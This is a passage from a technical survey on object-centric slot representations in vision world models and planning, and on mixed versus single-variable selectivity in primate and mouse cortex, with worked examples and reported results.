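where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices and $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. The probe projects both vectors into a smaller space and compares them there with a dot product, much as attention does. Most pairs come from different objects, so always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time.

| Network | Training | Accuracy (%) |
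|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | matching views of an image | 90.2 |
| ViT-Large | labelled images | 84.2 |
| CLIP | images with captions | 82.9 |
| MAE | filling in hidden patches | 76.3 |

All four networks are vision transformers of similar size, so architecture alone does not explain the differences. Li and colleagues attribute them to the training objective. They also tried a probe that guessed each patch's category and then compared the guesses. It did worse, which suggests that the networks can partly distinguish two objects of the same kind.

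A follow-up by an independent researcher, Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, shows how limited this ability is. For two patches of the same object at distance $d$, the probe's average probability of "same object" closely followed

$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c.$$

With DINOv3 on COCO, $\lambda$ was about 5.5 patches and $c$ about 0.43, so the part that depends on distance halves roughly every four patches. On another set of photographs, accuracy on pairs from the same object fell from 97.5% for the smallest objects to 61.6% for the largest. The probe was 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same category than two of different categories. Comparing feature similarity directly gave a gap of only 5 to 6 points, so similarity between patches does not fully explain the confusion.

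Slot methods fail in similar ways. They split large objects and combine objects of the same category, and they may inherit both failures from the features they reconstruct. But the probe's accuracy does not predict how well slots will work. In Bock and colleagues' experiments on VOC, DINOSAUR scored 44.4% with MAE features, 44.0% with DINO and 43.1% with DINOv2, and SPOT did better with MAE than with DINOv2. The networks in the two studies differed in size, which may account for some of the mismatch.

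Li and colleagues conclude that a network does not need a special architecture to learn which patches form an object. However, their probe was trained on labelled masks, so it shows that the information is present but not that an unsupervised method can extract it. The probe also predicts only whether two patches belong to the same object. It might link a hand to an arm and the arm to a shoulder but not the hand to the shoulder, and another step would still be needed to turn these predictions into a list of objects. Slots provide that list directly, although clustering the features after training might do so too.

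## Slots inside world models

The slots computed from a picture describe a single moment. An object-centric world model also predicts how those slots will change, including in response to an agent's actions.

### Encoding, predicting and planning

An encoder, usually one that engineers have trained beforehand and then frozen, turns each frame into a set of slots $S_t$. A second network $f$ takes the slots of the last few frames and the action $a_t$, and predicts the next slots:

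$$\hat{S}_{t+1} = f(S_{t-h+1}, \dots, S_t, a_t).$$

The output has the same format as the input, so the network can run on its own predictions and simulate many steps without drawing a picture. To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal into slots $S_g$ and searches for the actions that minimise

$$\lVert \hat{S}_{t+H} - S_g \rVert^2.$$

One common search method is the cross-entropy method. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, it draws 300 random action sequences, simulates each one, keeps the 30 that end closest to the goal, and draws new sequences similar to those. After 30 rounds, the system carries out the resulting plan, observes the scene again, and makes a new plan. Each plan takes 9,000 five-step simulations.

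Slots reduce the computation these simulations need. *Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) compared a slot model with DINO-WM, which predicts DINO features for 196 image patches of 384 numbers each. The slot model used six vectors of 128 numbers, about 1% as many numbers in total. Four of the vectors were slots, and the other two were apparently for the action and the agent's own position. Planning 50 episodes of Push-T, the simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block to a target, took 673 seconds with the slot model and 5,763 with DINO-WM.

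Comparing a prediction with the goal is harder because slots are interchangeable. If the goal image has the block in slot 1 and the prediction has it in slot 2, the distance between the two is large even if the block is in the right place. The planner can try every way of pairing the slots, or use an encoder such as SlotContrast, which keeps each object in the same slot.

### From C-SWM to C-JEPA

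*Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models* (Kipf, van der Pol and Welling, 2019) introduced C-SWM, an early model of this type. A convolutional network produces one mask per object, and another network turns each mask into a vector. A graph network, which passes messages between every pair of objects, then predicts how each vector will change. C-SWM never reconstructs an image. Training pulls the predicted state towards the actual next state. It also pushes randomly chosen states at least a fixed distance away, as *The Impact of Negative Sampling on Contrastive Structured World Models* (2021) explains. Without that push, the encoder could make every prediction perfect by giving all images the same code. According to *Towards an Interpretable Latent Space in Structured Models for Video Prediction* (2021), C-SWM also needs information about which object each action applies to.

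SlotFormer (2023) replaced the graph network with a transformer that predicts slots one step at a time, which suited richer videos. However, it still depended on reconstructing pixels. Nam and colleagues tested it on CLEVRER, a set of videos of colliding objects with questions about them. It correctly answered 47.3% of the counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened if one object had been absent, but only 11.1% without the reconstruction loss.

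Nam and colleagues' own model, C-JEPA, predicts slots without reconstructing pixels. During training, the recent history of some slots is hidden except for the earliest frame, which identifies the missing objects. The network must recover the hidden history as well as predict the future. If a ball's path is hidden, for example, the network can infer roughly where it was from how another ball bounces off it. Hiding the history is meant to stop the network from merely continuing each object's own motion.

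On CLEVRER, hiding four of the seven slots raised accuracy on counterfactual questions from 47.7% to 68.8%. With slots from another encoder, SAVi, hiding two raised it from 41.1% to 60.2%, but hiding four lowered it to 34.1%. The best number of slots to hide therefore depends on the encoder and has to be found by trial.

On Push-T, DINO-WM succeeded 91.3% of the time, but this fell to 60.7% when Nam and colleagues gave its predictor slots instead of patches. A different predictor raised success to 76.0%, and hiding slots during training raised it further to 88.7%. They concluded that object-centric representations are not enough without an objective that forces the network to learn interactions. They did not claim that the network learns true causes, because anything correlated with a hidden object can help predict it.

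### Whether better slots make better plans

Another possible explanation was that Nam and colleagues' slots came from VideoSAUR, which separates the objects in Push-T poorly. In August 2026, *Better Slots, Better Worlds* tested whether slot quality affects planning. The team kept the planner and the type of predictor fixed, and trained a separate world model on each of several SlotContrast encoders saved at different stages of training.

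Planning success on Push-T rose with slot quality, with a correlation of 0.96 for FG-ARI and 0.94 for mBO, but levelled off among the encoders with the highest scores. Both metrics were computed over whole videos, so a slot that switches objects lowers the score. The correlation doesn't prove that cleaner masks caused the improvement, since an encoder saved later in training may also have learned to describe each object more accurately.

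On OGBench-Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, the gains levelled off much earlier. The segmentation scores depend mostly on the large arm, so they are a weak measure of whether the small cube has a good slot. Random actions succeed 48% of the time there, compared with 2% on Push-T, because only the cube's final position counts.

The team then tested whether planning still needed two aids from C-JEPA: hiding slots during training and giving the model the agent's position directly. The table shows the mean percentage of successful Push-T episodes over three seeds. Standard deviations were between 1.9 and 6.6 points.

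| Encoder | Agent's position given | No slots hidden | One hidden | Two hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | yes | 85.3 | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| SlotContrast | no | 84.7 | 72.0 | 34.0 |
| VideoSAUR | yes | 73.3 | 85.3 | 83.3 |
| VideoSAUR | no | 74.7 | 52.0 | 49.3 |

With neither aid, SlotContrast's slots reached 84.7% and VideoSAUR's 74.7%. Both aids together raised VideoSAUR to 85.3%, in effect making up for poor slots. Hiding slots helped only with VideoSAUR, and only when the model also received the agent's position. The team suspects the model used that position as a shortcut to recover the hidden slots instead of learning how objects interact. This weakens Nam and colleagues' explanation, at least for Push-T.

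Part of the ten-point gap between the encoders may come from their pretrained features rather than from how well they separate objects. The team replaced SlotContrast's DINOv2 features with newer DINOv3 ones, but the VideoSAUR models may still have used DINOv2.

### New colours and new shapes

Slots might also help a world model cope with scenes unlike those in its training data. If a block's slot encodes its colour, changing the block from grey to red should change that slot and little else. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* tested this by changing one property at a time, without retraining. It compared the SlotContrast model with DINO-WM and LeWM, which learns its encoder from the task's own videos and compresses each frame into one vector.

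When the colours of objects in Push-T changed, the slot model kept the highest success rate. DINO-WM got only moderately worse, although it has no slots, and LeWM's success rate collapsed. A new background colour was difficult for all three, especially LeWM. On OGBench-Cube, the slot model and DINO-WM stayed close to their usual success rates under every change. With a new background colour or camera angle, LeWM did little better than random actions.

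Most of this robustness therefore seems to come from pretraining. DINO learned from a wide variety of photographs, so its features change less than pixels do when an object changes colour, and both successful models used features of this kind. LeWM has no pretrained features, but it also uses one vector per frame where DINO-WM uses one per patch, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of pretraining.

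All three models failed on objects with new shapes, such as an L or a square in place of the T-shaped block. A square block turns differently from a T when pushed, and the training videos didn't show how. Even if an encoder represented the new block perfectly in its slot, the predictor would still move it like a T.

These experiments support slots mainly as a compact description of a scene. A planner that uses slots is much faster than one that uses patches, nearly as successful, and perhaps slightly more robust to new colours. The main theoretical advantage of slots is that a model might handle new numbers and combinations of objects, but the study did not test this, since every Push-T episode has one agent and one block.

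### Tree search over slots

Other planners use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures one action at a time and spends most of its simulations on the branches that look best. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* applies this method to slots in a system called COMET. COMET attaches the action to each slot separately, because predicting every slot from a single action vector worked poorly. It also learns to score each slot's relevance to the current decision.

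Across eight tasks, COMET had a higher average score than its competitors early in training. It did best on visually simple tasks with one target among several distractors. On a shooting game in which most of the objects matter, it scored about the same as the others. It did not beat them at lifting a cube with a robot arm, probably because the encoder sometimes put the cube and the background into one slot, leaving no separate representation of the cube to plan with.

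Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*. They started with EfficientZeroV2, an existing algorithm without slots, and replaced its image encoder with a frozen slot encoder and its other networks with graph networks, keeping nearly all the settings the same. Their version, ObjectZero, learned faster than several other slot-based methods on a reaching task, but it only matched EfficientZeroV2 on both reaching and lifting, so slots brought no clear gain.

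### Which slot an action changes

Even slots that separate objects perfectly do not show which object an action affects. Suppose a lamp flickers almost every time a robot pushes a ball. A model trained on recordings could represent the push as the cause of the flicker and still predict the recordings well.

Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, simulated this problem with seven variables that were already separate, of which four were objects and three were irrelevant quantities. Each action struck one object, and the effect then spread to others. In the training data, the irrelevant quantities had a correlation of 0.95 with the action. The model had to choose where the action entered, and a preference for sparse links pushed it to choose a single variable. It did so, but chose an irrelevant one in every test case. As in the coloured lighting example, the preference for few links did not ensure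 that the model chose the right one.

To fix this, they ran the simulator twice from exactly the same state, once with the action and once without, so any difference between the runs was caused by the action. The model, trained to choose the variable that changed first, found the right object in 99.95% of cases. This method requires returning to an earlier state exactly, which a robot in a kitchen cannot do. The model with the lowest prediction error in these tests had no mechanism for locating where an action enters, so the problem could not have been detected from prediction error alone.

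### Directions for colour and shape

The theorems about slots allow a slot that holds exactly one object to mix that object's properties. In the Push-T experiments, each slot was a list of 128 numbers, and training did not require any of them to represent colour or position.

*LinSlot* tested whether properties have a simpler structure in ordinary slots. It rendered pairs of pictures that differed in one property of one object, such as a red cube that became blue, and subtracted the object's slot in the first picture from its slot in the second. It then made the same change to a different object, such as a red cylinder. If a slot is a sum of vectors for its object's properties, both subtractions should give the same direction. The table gives the cosine similarity between directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular.

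| Pictures | Model | Same change | Different properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Easy | slot attention | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| CLEVR-Hard | slot attention | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| CLEVR-Tex | SlotDiffusion | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| MOVi-C | CODA | 0.22 | 0.10 |

The same change gave similar but not identical directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.66, or an angle of about 49 degrees. On the more detailed MOVi-C scenes, the angle was about 77 degrees, which the team attributes to slots that split or merge objects. Even so, adding the red-to-blue direction to a red object's slot generally made the decoder draw the object blue.

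These directions are not single coordinates. On CLEVR-Easy, where each slot has 64 numbers, colour changes spread over roughly five directions, position changes over six and shape changes over four. Some had recognisable meanings. In CLEVR-Hard, for example, the main colour direction changed an object's brightness. But the team found these directions using pairs of pictures made for the purpose, which an unsupervised learner would not have.

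### Finding the properties without labels

LinSlot is designed to find such directions by itself. It first trains slot attention as usual, then projects each slot onto 192 learned directions. A set of smaller vectors called blocks compete for these projections, much as slots compete for pixels. Each block must be a weighted mixture of 64 learned prototypes, and the slot must be close to a sum of contributions from its blocks. Ideally, one block would hold the object's colour and another its shape.

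The test pictures contained two or three objects each. CLEVR-Easy varies colour, shape and position, CLEVR-Hard adds material and size and has 137 colours, and CLEVR-Tex has objects and backgrounds with realistic textures. LinSlot had better DCI disentanglement and completeness than slot attention and two other models on the first two sets, and roughly matched the best of them on the third. The paper also gives detailed scores of 0.97 for disentanglement and 0.73 for completeness, but doesn't name the data set for them. These scores mean that each part of the code described almost only one property, but some properties were spread over several parts. Without the two-phase training, the scores fell to 0.85 and 0.60.

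Swapping blocks between two objects in a picture usually exchanged only the intended property. The team also takes the small differences between seeds as a sign that its identifiability theorem works in practice. That inference is weak, because the theorem requires the blocks together to contain no more numbers than the slot, but the trained models used 8 or 16 blocks of 192 numbers each for a slot of 192 numbers. The theorem also assumes the slots are given, so it does not guarantee that the model finds the right objects.

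### Building the properties in

Majellaro, Collu and colleagues (2024), in *Explicitly Disentangled Representations in Object-Centric Learning*, instead decide before training which numbers will describe which property. Their model, DISA, divides the numbers in each slot into four groups, one each for texture, shape, position and scale.

Position and scale come from a formula. If $w_j$ is the slot's attention to location $j$ and $g_j$ is that location's coordinate, the position is the weighted average

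$$p = \frac{\sum_j w_j g_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

and the scale is the weighted standard deviation around it. Both have a horizontal and a vertical part, so these four numbers have a fixed meaning.

To separate shape from texture, DISA controls the input to each part of the network. The shape encoder receives the image through a filter that responds to edges and removes much of the colour, and the model must draw each object's mask without the texture group. A separate encoder fills the texture group from the original image, and a second decoder colours in the object using all four groups. An extra penalty discourages shape information from entering the texture group and texture information from entering the shape group.

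Majellaro and colleagues report that this produced the intended separation in most cases on three synthetic data sets. DISA divided scenes into objects at least as well as the models they compared it with, and reconstructed the images better. They could also transfer the texture of one object to another with a different shape. But DISA doesn't necessarily separate properties within a group, so colour and material, which are both in the texture group, can still be mixed.

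Occlusion also affects the numbers that have a fixed meaning. Suppose a ball of radius 0.2 sits at the centre of a picture whose coordinates run from −1 to 1, and a box covers its right half. If the slot attends only to the visible half, the formula puts the ball 0.08 to the left of its true position and reduces its horizontal scale from 0.10 to 0.05. The position coordinate would change whenever the box moved, even if the ball stayed still.

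## Single-variable neurons and mixed selectivity in primate cortex

A slot that holds exactly one object can still mix that object's properties, and a neuron might also mix variables. Monkeys learn to tell faces apart and to follow rules without anyone labeling the neurons in their cortex. Neuroscientists can record these neurons individually and check whether each follows a single variable. Some studies have found neurons close to this ideal. In others, many neurons responded to several variables at once, a property known as mixed selectivity.

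### One formula for three kinds of neuron

Suppose a monkey sees either a star or a circle, and one of two rules is in force. Let $s$ be 1 for the star and 0 for the circle, and let $c$ be 1 under the first rule and 0 under the second. A simple model of a neuron's firing rate, measured from its resting level, is

$$r = a\,s + b\,c + g\,s\,c.$$

A neuron has pure selectivity if only $a$ or only $b$ is nonzero. It has linear mixed selectivity if $a$ and $b$ are both nonzero but $g$ is zero, so that the rule adds the same amount to the rate whichever picture is on the screen. If $g$ is nonzero, the effect of the picture depends on the rule, and the neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity. The table gives an example of each, with rates in spikes per second above rest.

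| Neuron | $a$ | $b$ | $g$ | Circle, rule 2 | Star, rule 2 | Circle, rule 1 | Star, rule 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Linear mixed | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Nonlinear mixed | 10 | 5 | −15 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Definitions of "mixed selectivity" vary. The review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* reserves the term for the nonlinear kind, because only that kind provides the computational benefit that made the term popular.

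### The exclusive-or task

The benefit shows up in a task with two opposite rules. Under rule 1 the monkey should press a button for the circle and not for the star, and under rule 2 it should do the reverse. The monkey should therefore press when exactly one of $s$ and $c$ equals 1, which is the exclusive-or function.

Suppose a downstream neuron is a linear readout, meaning that it takes a weighted sum of many other neurons' rates and triggers a press if the total exceeds a threshold $\theta$. If all of its inputs are pure or linear mixed neurons, the total is $\alpha s + \beta c$ for some numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The monkey must press for the star under rule 2 and for the circle under rule 1, so $\alpha > \theta$ and $\beta > \theta$. It must not press for the circle under rule 2, where the total is 0, so $\theta$ cannot be negative. The total for the star under rule 1 is then $\alpha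 + \beta > 2\theta \geq \theta$, so the monkey wrongly presses. Adding more neurons of these two kinds would not help, because their weighted sum always has the same form.

Adding a single neuron with the response $r = sc$ solves the problem. The readout can then compute $s + c - 2sc$, which is 0, 1, 1 and 0 in the four conditions, and a threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer in all four.

The advantage of mixed selectivity grows with the number of variables. Three yes-or-no variables make eight conditions, and there are 35 ways to divide these into two groups of four. A linear readout from neurons that each encode one variable can reproduce only 7 of these divisions exactly. Three are the variables themselves, and the other four are majority votes, such as "at least two of the three". Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) argue that the brain should mix variables because highly specialised neurons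 produce activity with few dimensions, which prevents a linear readout from generating many of the responses that depend on several variables at once.

### Mixed neurons in prefrontal cortex

The best-known evidence for mixed selectivity comes from the prefrontal cortex, which is important for following rules and holding things in memory. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti, Earl Miller, Stefano Fusi and others analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember a sequence of pictures. Many neurons responded to combinations of the picture, its place in the sequence and the type of memory test. After the team removed individual neurons' selectivity for one of these variables from the data, they could still decode that variable from the population's activity.

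They also estimated the dimensionality of the activity, the number of independent directions in which it varied across the conditions. The dimensionality collapsed on trials when the monkeys made mistakes, which fits the idea that they relied on the extra dimensions. But a distracted monkey might both make more mistakes and have weaker responses of every kind, so the correlation does not show that losing dimensions caused the errors.

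Mixed selectivity could arise by chance if each neuron received random connections from neurons that carry the task variables. The middle layer of Rosenblatt's early perceptron was connected this way. *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity seen in PFC* (Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2014) compared models of this type with recordings from monkeys that saw two pictures in a row and responded after a one-second delay. Random connections only partly explained the mixing. The model came closer to the recordings when its random network was adjusted with a rule inspired by Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together.

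Other recordings show less mixing. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* reports only limited nonlinear selectivity in either area, though more in the prefrontal one. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, monkeys judged whether two numbers were the same. Some prefrontal neurons responded only to number, some only to order, some only to the decision, and others to combinations of these. The results may disagree because the tasks differ in how many combinations of variables the animal must distinguish.

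### Sorting neurons into types

Neurons that mix variables could still form types if many of them mixed the variables in the same proportions. In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for such types in public recordings from 13,733 neurons in 43 regions of the mouse cortex, made while mice turned a wheel to move a picture to the centre of a screen. They estimated how strongly each neuron responded to eight variables, including the side and contrast of the picture, the mouse's choice, the reward, and movements of the wheel and whiskers, and so represented each neuron as a point in an eight-dimensional space.

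A standard clustering algorithm will divide any cloud of points into groups, even if it has no real clusters. The team therefore generated artificial neurons from a single bell-shaped cloud with the same average and correlations as the real data, and ran the algorithm on both. A region counted as having types of neurons only if its groups were significantly tighter than those in the artificial cloud. Only the primary visual area, the primary auditory area and part of the primary area for touch passed, all of which receive input from the senses early on.

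Even in those three regions, the types did not consist of single-variable neurons. In the primary visual area, for example, the variables that mattered most for the grouping were the side on which the picture usually appeared, whisker movement, contrast and the mouse's choice. Regions further from the senses had weaker grouping and more dimensions. By the team's measure, a linear readout could make more than 90% of the distinctions tested in every region.

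The study covers mice in one task, and its model explained only 16% of the variation in firing on average, so the neurons may also have followed unmeasured variables. The test shows that neurons do not fall into groups, but it does not rule out neurons that follow a single variable. Fusi, a senior author, says in the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades* that specialised neurons exist but "are the exceptions". The final version appeared in *Nature* in July 2026, according to SciTechDaily's *A Massive Study Reveals the Brain Is Far More Flexible*, and the group is now looking at human recordings.

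Some of the earlier evidence for specialised neurons may reflect how researchers chose which neurons to record. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* quotes supporters of specialisation who cite a 2019 study and a 2021 follow-up on rat prefrontal neurons tuned to confidence and reward. Liam Paninski, another senior author of the mouse study, replied that such experiments typically use a single electrode, which can miss quieter neighbouring neurons that respond to a range of stimuli. Newer probes reduce this bias by recording from many neurons at once.

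### An axis for each face cell

The strongest evidence for orderly coding by single neurons in primates comes from research on faces. The inferotemporal cortex, on the underside of the brain's temporal lobe, contains several small regions called face patches, where most neurons respond mainly to faces. In 2017 Le Chang and Doris Tsao showed monkeys a large set of computer-generated faces and described each face by a list of numbers. Some numbers gave the face's shape (the positions of the eyes, mouth and outline), and the rest gave its appearance (the skin texture once shape is removed).

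They found that a face cell computes a weighted sum of these numbers, which *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* writes as

$$r = \mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{f} + c_0.$$

Here $\mathbf{f}$ is the list of features, $c_0$ is a constant, and the weights $\mathbf{c}$ define the cell's preferred axis. Suppose there are only two features, face width and the distance between the eyes, with weights 3 and 4. The cell's rate rises by 3 if the face becomes one unit wider. If the face becomes four units wider and the eyes move three units closer together, the changes cancel and the rate stays the same.

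This invariance separates the axis code from its main alternative, in which each cell stores an example face and responds less the more a face differs from it in any direction. Chang and Tsao found that responses stayed flat along directions perpendicular to a cell's axis. They could also reconstruct the faces from the responses of about 200 cells using a linear formula.

Whether such a cell has pure selectivity depends on which variables are used to describe the face. The cell has linear mixed selectivity for width and eye distance, but pure selectivity if $3 \times \text{width} + 4 \times \text{distance}$ is treated as a single variable. The same ambiguity arises between storing hue and position and storing their sum and difference. The axis code alone therefore does not show that face cells encode variables a person would name.

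In a commentary on *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Rossion and Taubert (2017) objected to the claim that the study had "cracked the code" for recognising individuals. Earlier researchers had already reported that face cells vary in their responses to different faces and had proposed that whole populations of cells encode identity. In Rossion and Taubert's view, the idea that one neuron responds to one person was never a serious alternative.

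Two further results complicate the idea of a fixed axis. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* used realistic pictures of monkeys with eyes, mouths, heads and bodies swapped between individuals. Neurons in two of the patches responded mainly to individual parts, such as the eyes, and were little affected by how the parts were combined. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* compared face cells' axes for faces with their axes for other objects and found no correlation between the two. The axis for faces also changed during the response. At first it matched the axis for objects, which would help the monkey detect that something is a face. It switched about 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, so a label that fits a cell early in its response may be wrong later.

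### Matching β-VAE units to face cells

Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, compared the responses of single face cells in macaques with the variables learned by a β-VAE, to test whether the cells follow those variables. They trained the β-VAE on unlabelled pictures of faces. Its extra penalty on information tends to separate factors, and some of its coordinates corresponded to recognisable properties such as age and gender.

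Matching one coordinate to one neuron is a stricter test than the usual method of predicting each neuron's response from all of a model's units at once. Suppose one neuron tracks age and another tracks gender. A model that stores the sum and difference of age and gender can still predict both neurons perfectly, because the prediction formula can undo the mixture. If each neuron can be paired with only one unit, the mixture lowers the correlation, as it does in the MCC. One-to-one matching therefore tests whether the model and the neurons have the same axes.

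Higgins and colleagues report that single β-VAE coordinates matched single neurons more closely than the units of other models did. These models included the Active Appearance Model, a handcrafted description of faces by shape and texture, and deep networks trained with labels to classify images. They also used the β-VAE to reconstruct new faces from the activity of a handful of cells. They took these results as a sign that the visual brain may learn with a disentangling objective.

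The match does not fully support that conclusion. A β-VAE gets its axes mainly from the noise added separately to each latent variable, whereas the brain may favour similar axes for some other reason. Two learning systems can also find the same axes because the same directions stand out in the same kind of data. The result shows that the β-VAE describes these neurons well, but it is weaker evidence about how they came to respond as they do.

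The names of the variables are also less certain than the match between cells and coordinates. People choose a name like "age" by looking at latent traversals, and a coordinate with that name can combine age with gender, as one did in the original β-VAE. If face cells mainly respond to parts, a cell matched to an "age" coordinate might be responding to eye shape, which changes with age in the pictures. Swapping the eyes between faces, as the study of local features did, could distinguish the two explanations.

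A one-to-one match is also easier to find by chance with more units, as with the pure-noise codes that Joshi and colleagues scored. Comparisons with other models help rule out chance, but a match for some cells in one face patch is little evidence about the rest of the cortex.

*Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network* (Soulos and Isik, 2024) applied a similar approach to people. Its model learned coordinates for properties such as rotation, lighting and hairstyle without labels, and human raters could interpret most of them. The coordinates also predicted brain scans well. However, each point in a scan combines the activity of very many neurons, so the scans cannot show whether any single neuron follows one coordinate.

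### Separate directions through mixed neurons

A population of neurons with mixed selectivity can still represent each variable along its own direction in the space of firing rates, even if no single neuron's axis lines up with that direction. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a square drawn in the space of three neurons' firing rates.

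Let the two variables be context and value (whether a correct response earns a reward). Suppose each neuron has a rate of 10 on average, and that the first context raises the three rates by 2, 2 and −1 and the second lowers them by the same amounts. Rewarded trials change the rates by 2, −1 and 2, and unrewarded trials by the opposite. The four conditions then have these rates:

| Condition | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
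|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1, reward | 14 | 11 | 11 |
| Context 1, no reward | 10 | 13 | 7 |
| Context 2, reward | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| Context 2, no reward | 6 | 9 | 9 |

Every neuron responds to both variables, so none has pure selectivity. But when the rates are plotted on three axes, the four conditions form the corners of a square with sides of length 6. Changing the context moves the activity along one side, and changing the value moves it along the perpendicular side. The sum $2r_1 + 2r_2 - r_3$ is 39 in the first context and 21 in the second, whatever the value. The sum $2r_1 - r_2 + 2r_3$ is 39 with a reward and 21 without, whatever the context. This is a disentangled code, rotated so that its directions no longer line up with individual neurons.

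Bernardi and colleagues measure this kind of organisation by training a linear decoder on some conditions and testing it on others. For instance, they might train it to tell the two contexts apart using only rewarded trials, then test it on unrewarded ones. They call its accuracy cross-condition generalisation performance, or CCGP, and say that a variable is in an "abstract format" if its CCGP is well above chance. The decoder works perfectly on the square. If the four conditions were instead scattered at random in the activity space of many neurons, a decoder trained on all of them could still separate the contexts, but one trained only on rewarded trials would not be expected to work on unrewarded ones.

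No linear readout can separate the square's two diagonals, which is the exclusive-or of context and value, because each neuron's rates sum to 20 on both diagonals. A small nonlinear term fixes this. Adding −0.5, 1 and 1 to the three neurons' rates in the first and last conditions of the table, and subtracting the same amounts in the other two, bends the square out of its plane. The sum $-r_1 + 2r_2 + 2r_3$ is then 34.5 on one diagonal and 25.5 on the other, while the two earlier sums still give 39 and 21. A code can therefore keep its variables in consistent directions and still support an exclusive-or, though the exclusive-or signal here is half as large as the other two, so noise would disturb it more easily.

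### Monkeys that inferred a hidden context

Bernardi and colleagues looked for this arrangement in 1,378 neurons from two monkeys. They recorded 629 in the hippocampus and the rest in two prefrontal areas, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. On each trial a monkey saw one of four familiar pictures and had to release a button or keep holding it. Some correct responses earned a drink. Every 50 to 70 trials, without warning, the correct responses and rewards for all four pictures changed.

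Nothing on the screen indicated which context applied. After a change, the monkeys usually got the first picture wrong, but then did better than chance on pictures they had not yet seen in the new context. They seem to have inferred the new rule from their first mistakes, so their brains had to represent a context that no single picture showed.

The four pictures in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be split into two equal groups in 35 ways. Just before a picture appeared, a linear decoder could detect most of these splits from activity left over from the previous trial, but few had high CCGP. Context and value were in an abstract format in all three areas. The monkey's previous action was in an abstract format in the two prefrontal areas but not in the hippocampus, although a decoder could still detect it there.

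Neurons that followed only one variable were rare, and the abstract format did not depend mainly on them. The activity did not form a perfect box either. The team simulated perfect boxes with sides chosen to give the observed CCGP. Averaged over all 35 divisions, a linear decoder was less accurate on these boxes than on the real neurons, where its accuracy was 0.70 in the hippocampus, 0.75 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.74 in the anterior cingulate (chance is 0.5). The cortex therefore appears to use something like the bent square.

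The arrangement also changed within a trial. After the picture appeared, a decoder could still identify the context from activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex about 90% of the time, but CCGP fell to chance, meaning that the representation of context no longer generalised. During this period, when the monkey was choosing a response, the representations of value and action became abstract in all three areas.

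Bernardi and colleagues also compared correct trials with errors. CCGP for context was lower on errors, by 0.107 in the hippocampus, 0.069 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.065 in the anterior cingulate. Ordinary decoding accuracy also fell, by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053 respectively, but these changes were not significant, largely because they varied much more between resamplings of the data. The researchers take these results as evidence that the geometry matters to behaviour. But in the two prefrontal areas the two measures fell by almost the same amount, so the comparison does not clearly separate a loss of abstract format from a general loss of information.

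The study of number comparisons found a similar arrangement. Early in the trial, number was mixed with order. Later, the decision "same" or "different" occupied a few directions that did not depend on the numbers, and a decoder for the decision also worked on new pairs.

### Energy, range and single-variable neurons

A linear readout works equally well however a square of neural responses is rotated, so something else must determine whether the square's sides align with individual neurons. Neurons cannot have negative firing rates, and firing uses energy. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) proves that, under certain conditions, the nonnegative code that uses the least energy has neurons that each encode a single variable.

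A small example shows why. Suppose two independent variables $u$ and $v$ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability. Single-variable neurons need a baseline of 1 to keep their rates from going negative, so their rates are $u + 1$ and $v + 1$. If energy use is the average squared rate, each neuron uses 2 and the pair uses 4. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, the neurons follow $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(u-v)/\sqrt{2}$. These can fall to −1.41, so each neuron needs a baseline of 1.41. Each neuron then uses 3 and the pair uses 6, although the rotated code contains the same information and a readout can recover it with weights of the same size.

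The extra cost comes entirely from the baseline, which depends on the lowest value the combination can take. If $u$ and $v$ have a correlation of 0.8 but every pair of their values still occurs, the costs remain 4 and 6, and the single-variable neurons still have the lower cost. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) proves that the optimal code separates the variables whenever the data include every pairing of their extreme values.

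Suppose instead that $u$ and $v$ take only the pairs $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, equally often. They are uncorrelated but never both extreme. The rotated neurons now need a baseline of only 0.71, and their mean squared activities add up to 2. The single-variable neurons still need a baseline of 1, and their mean squared activities add up to 3. The neurons that use less activity therefore mix $u$ and $v$, following their sum and difference, whose values do occur in every combination.

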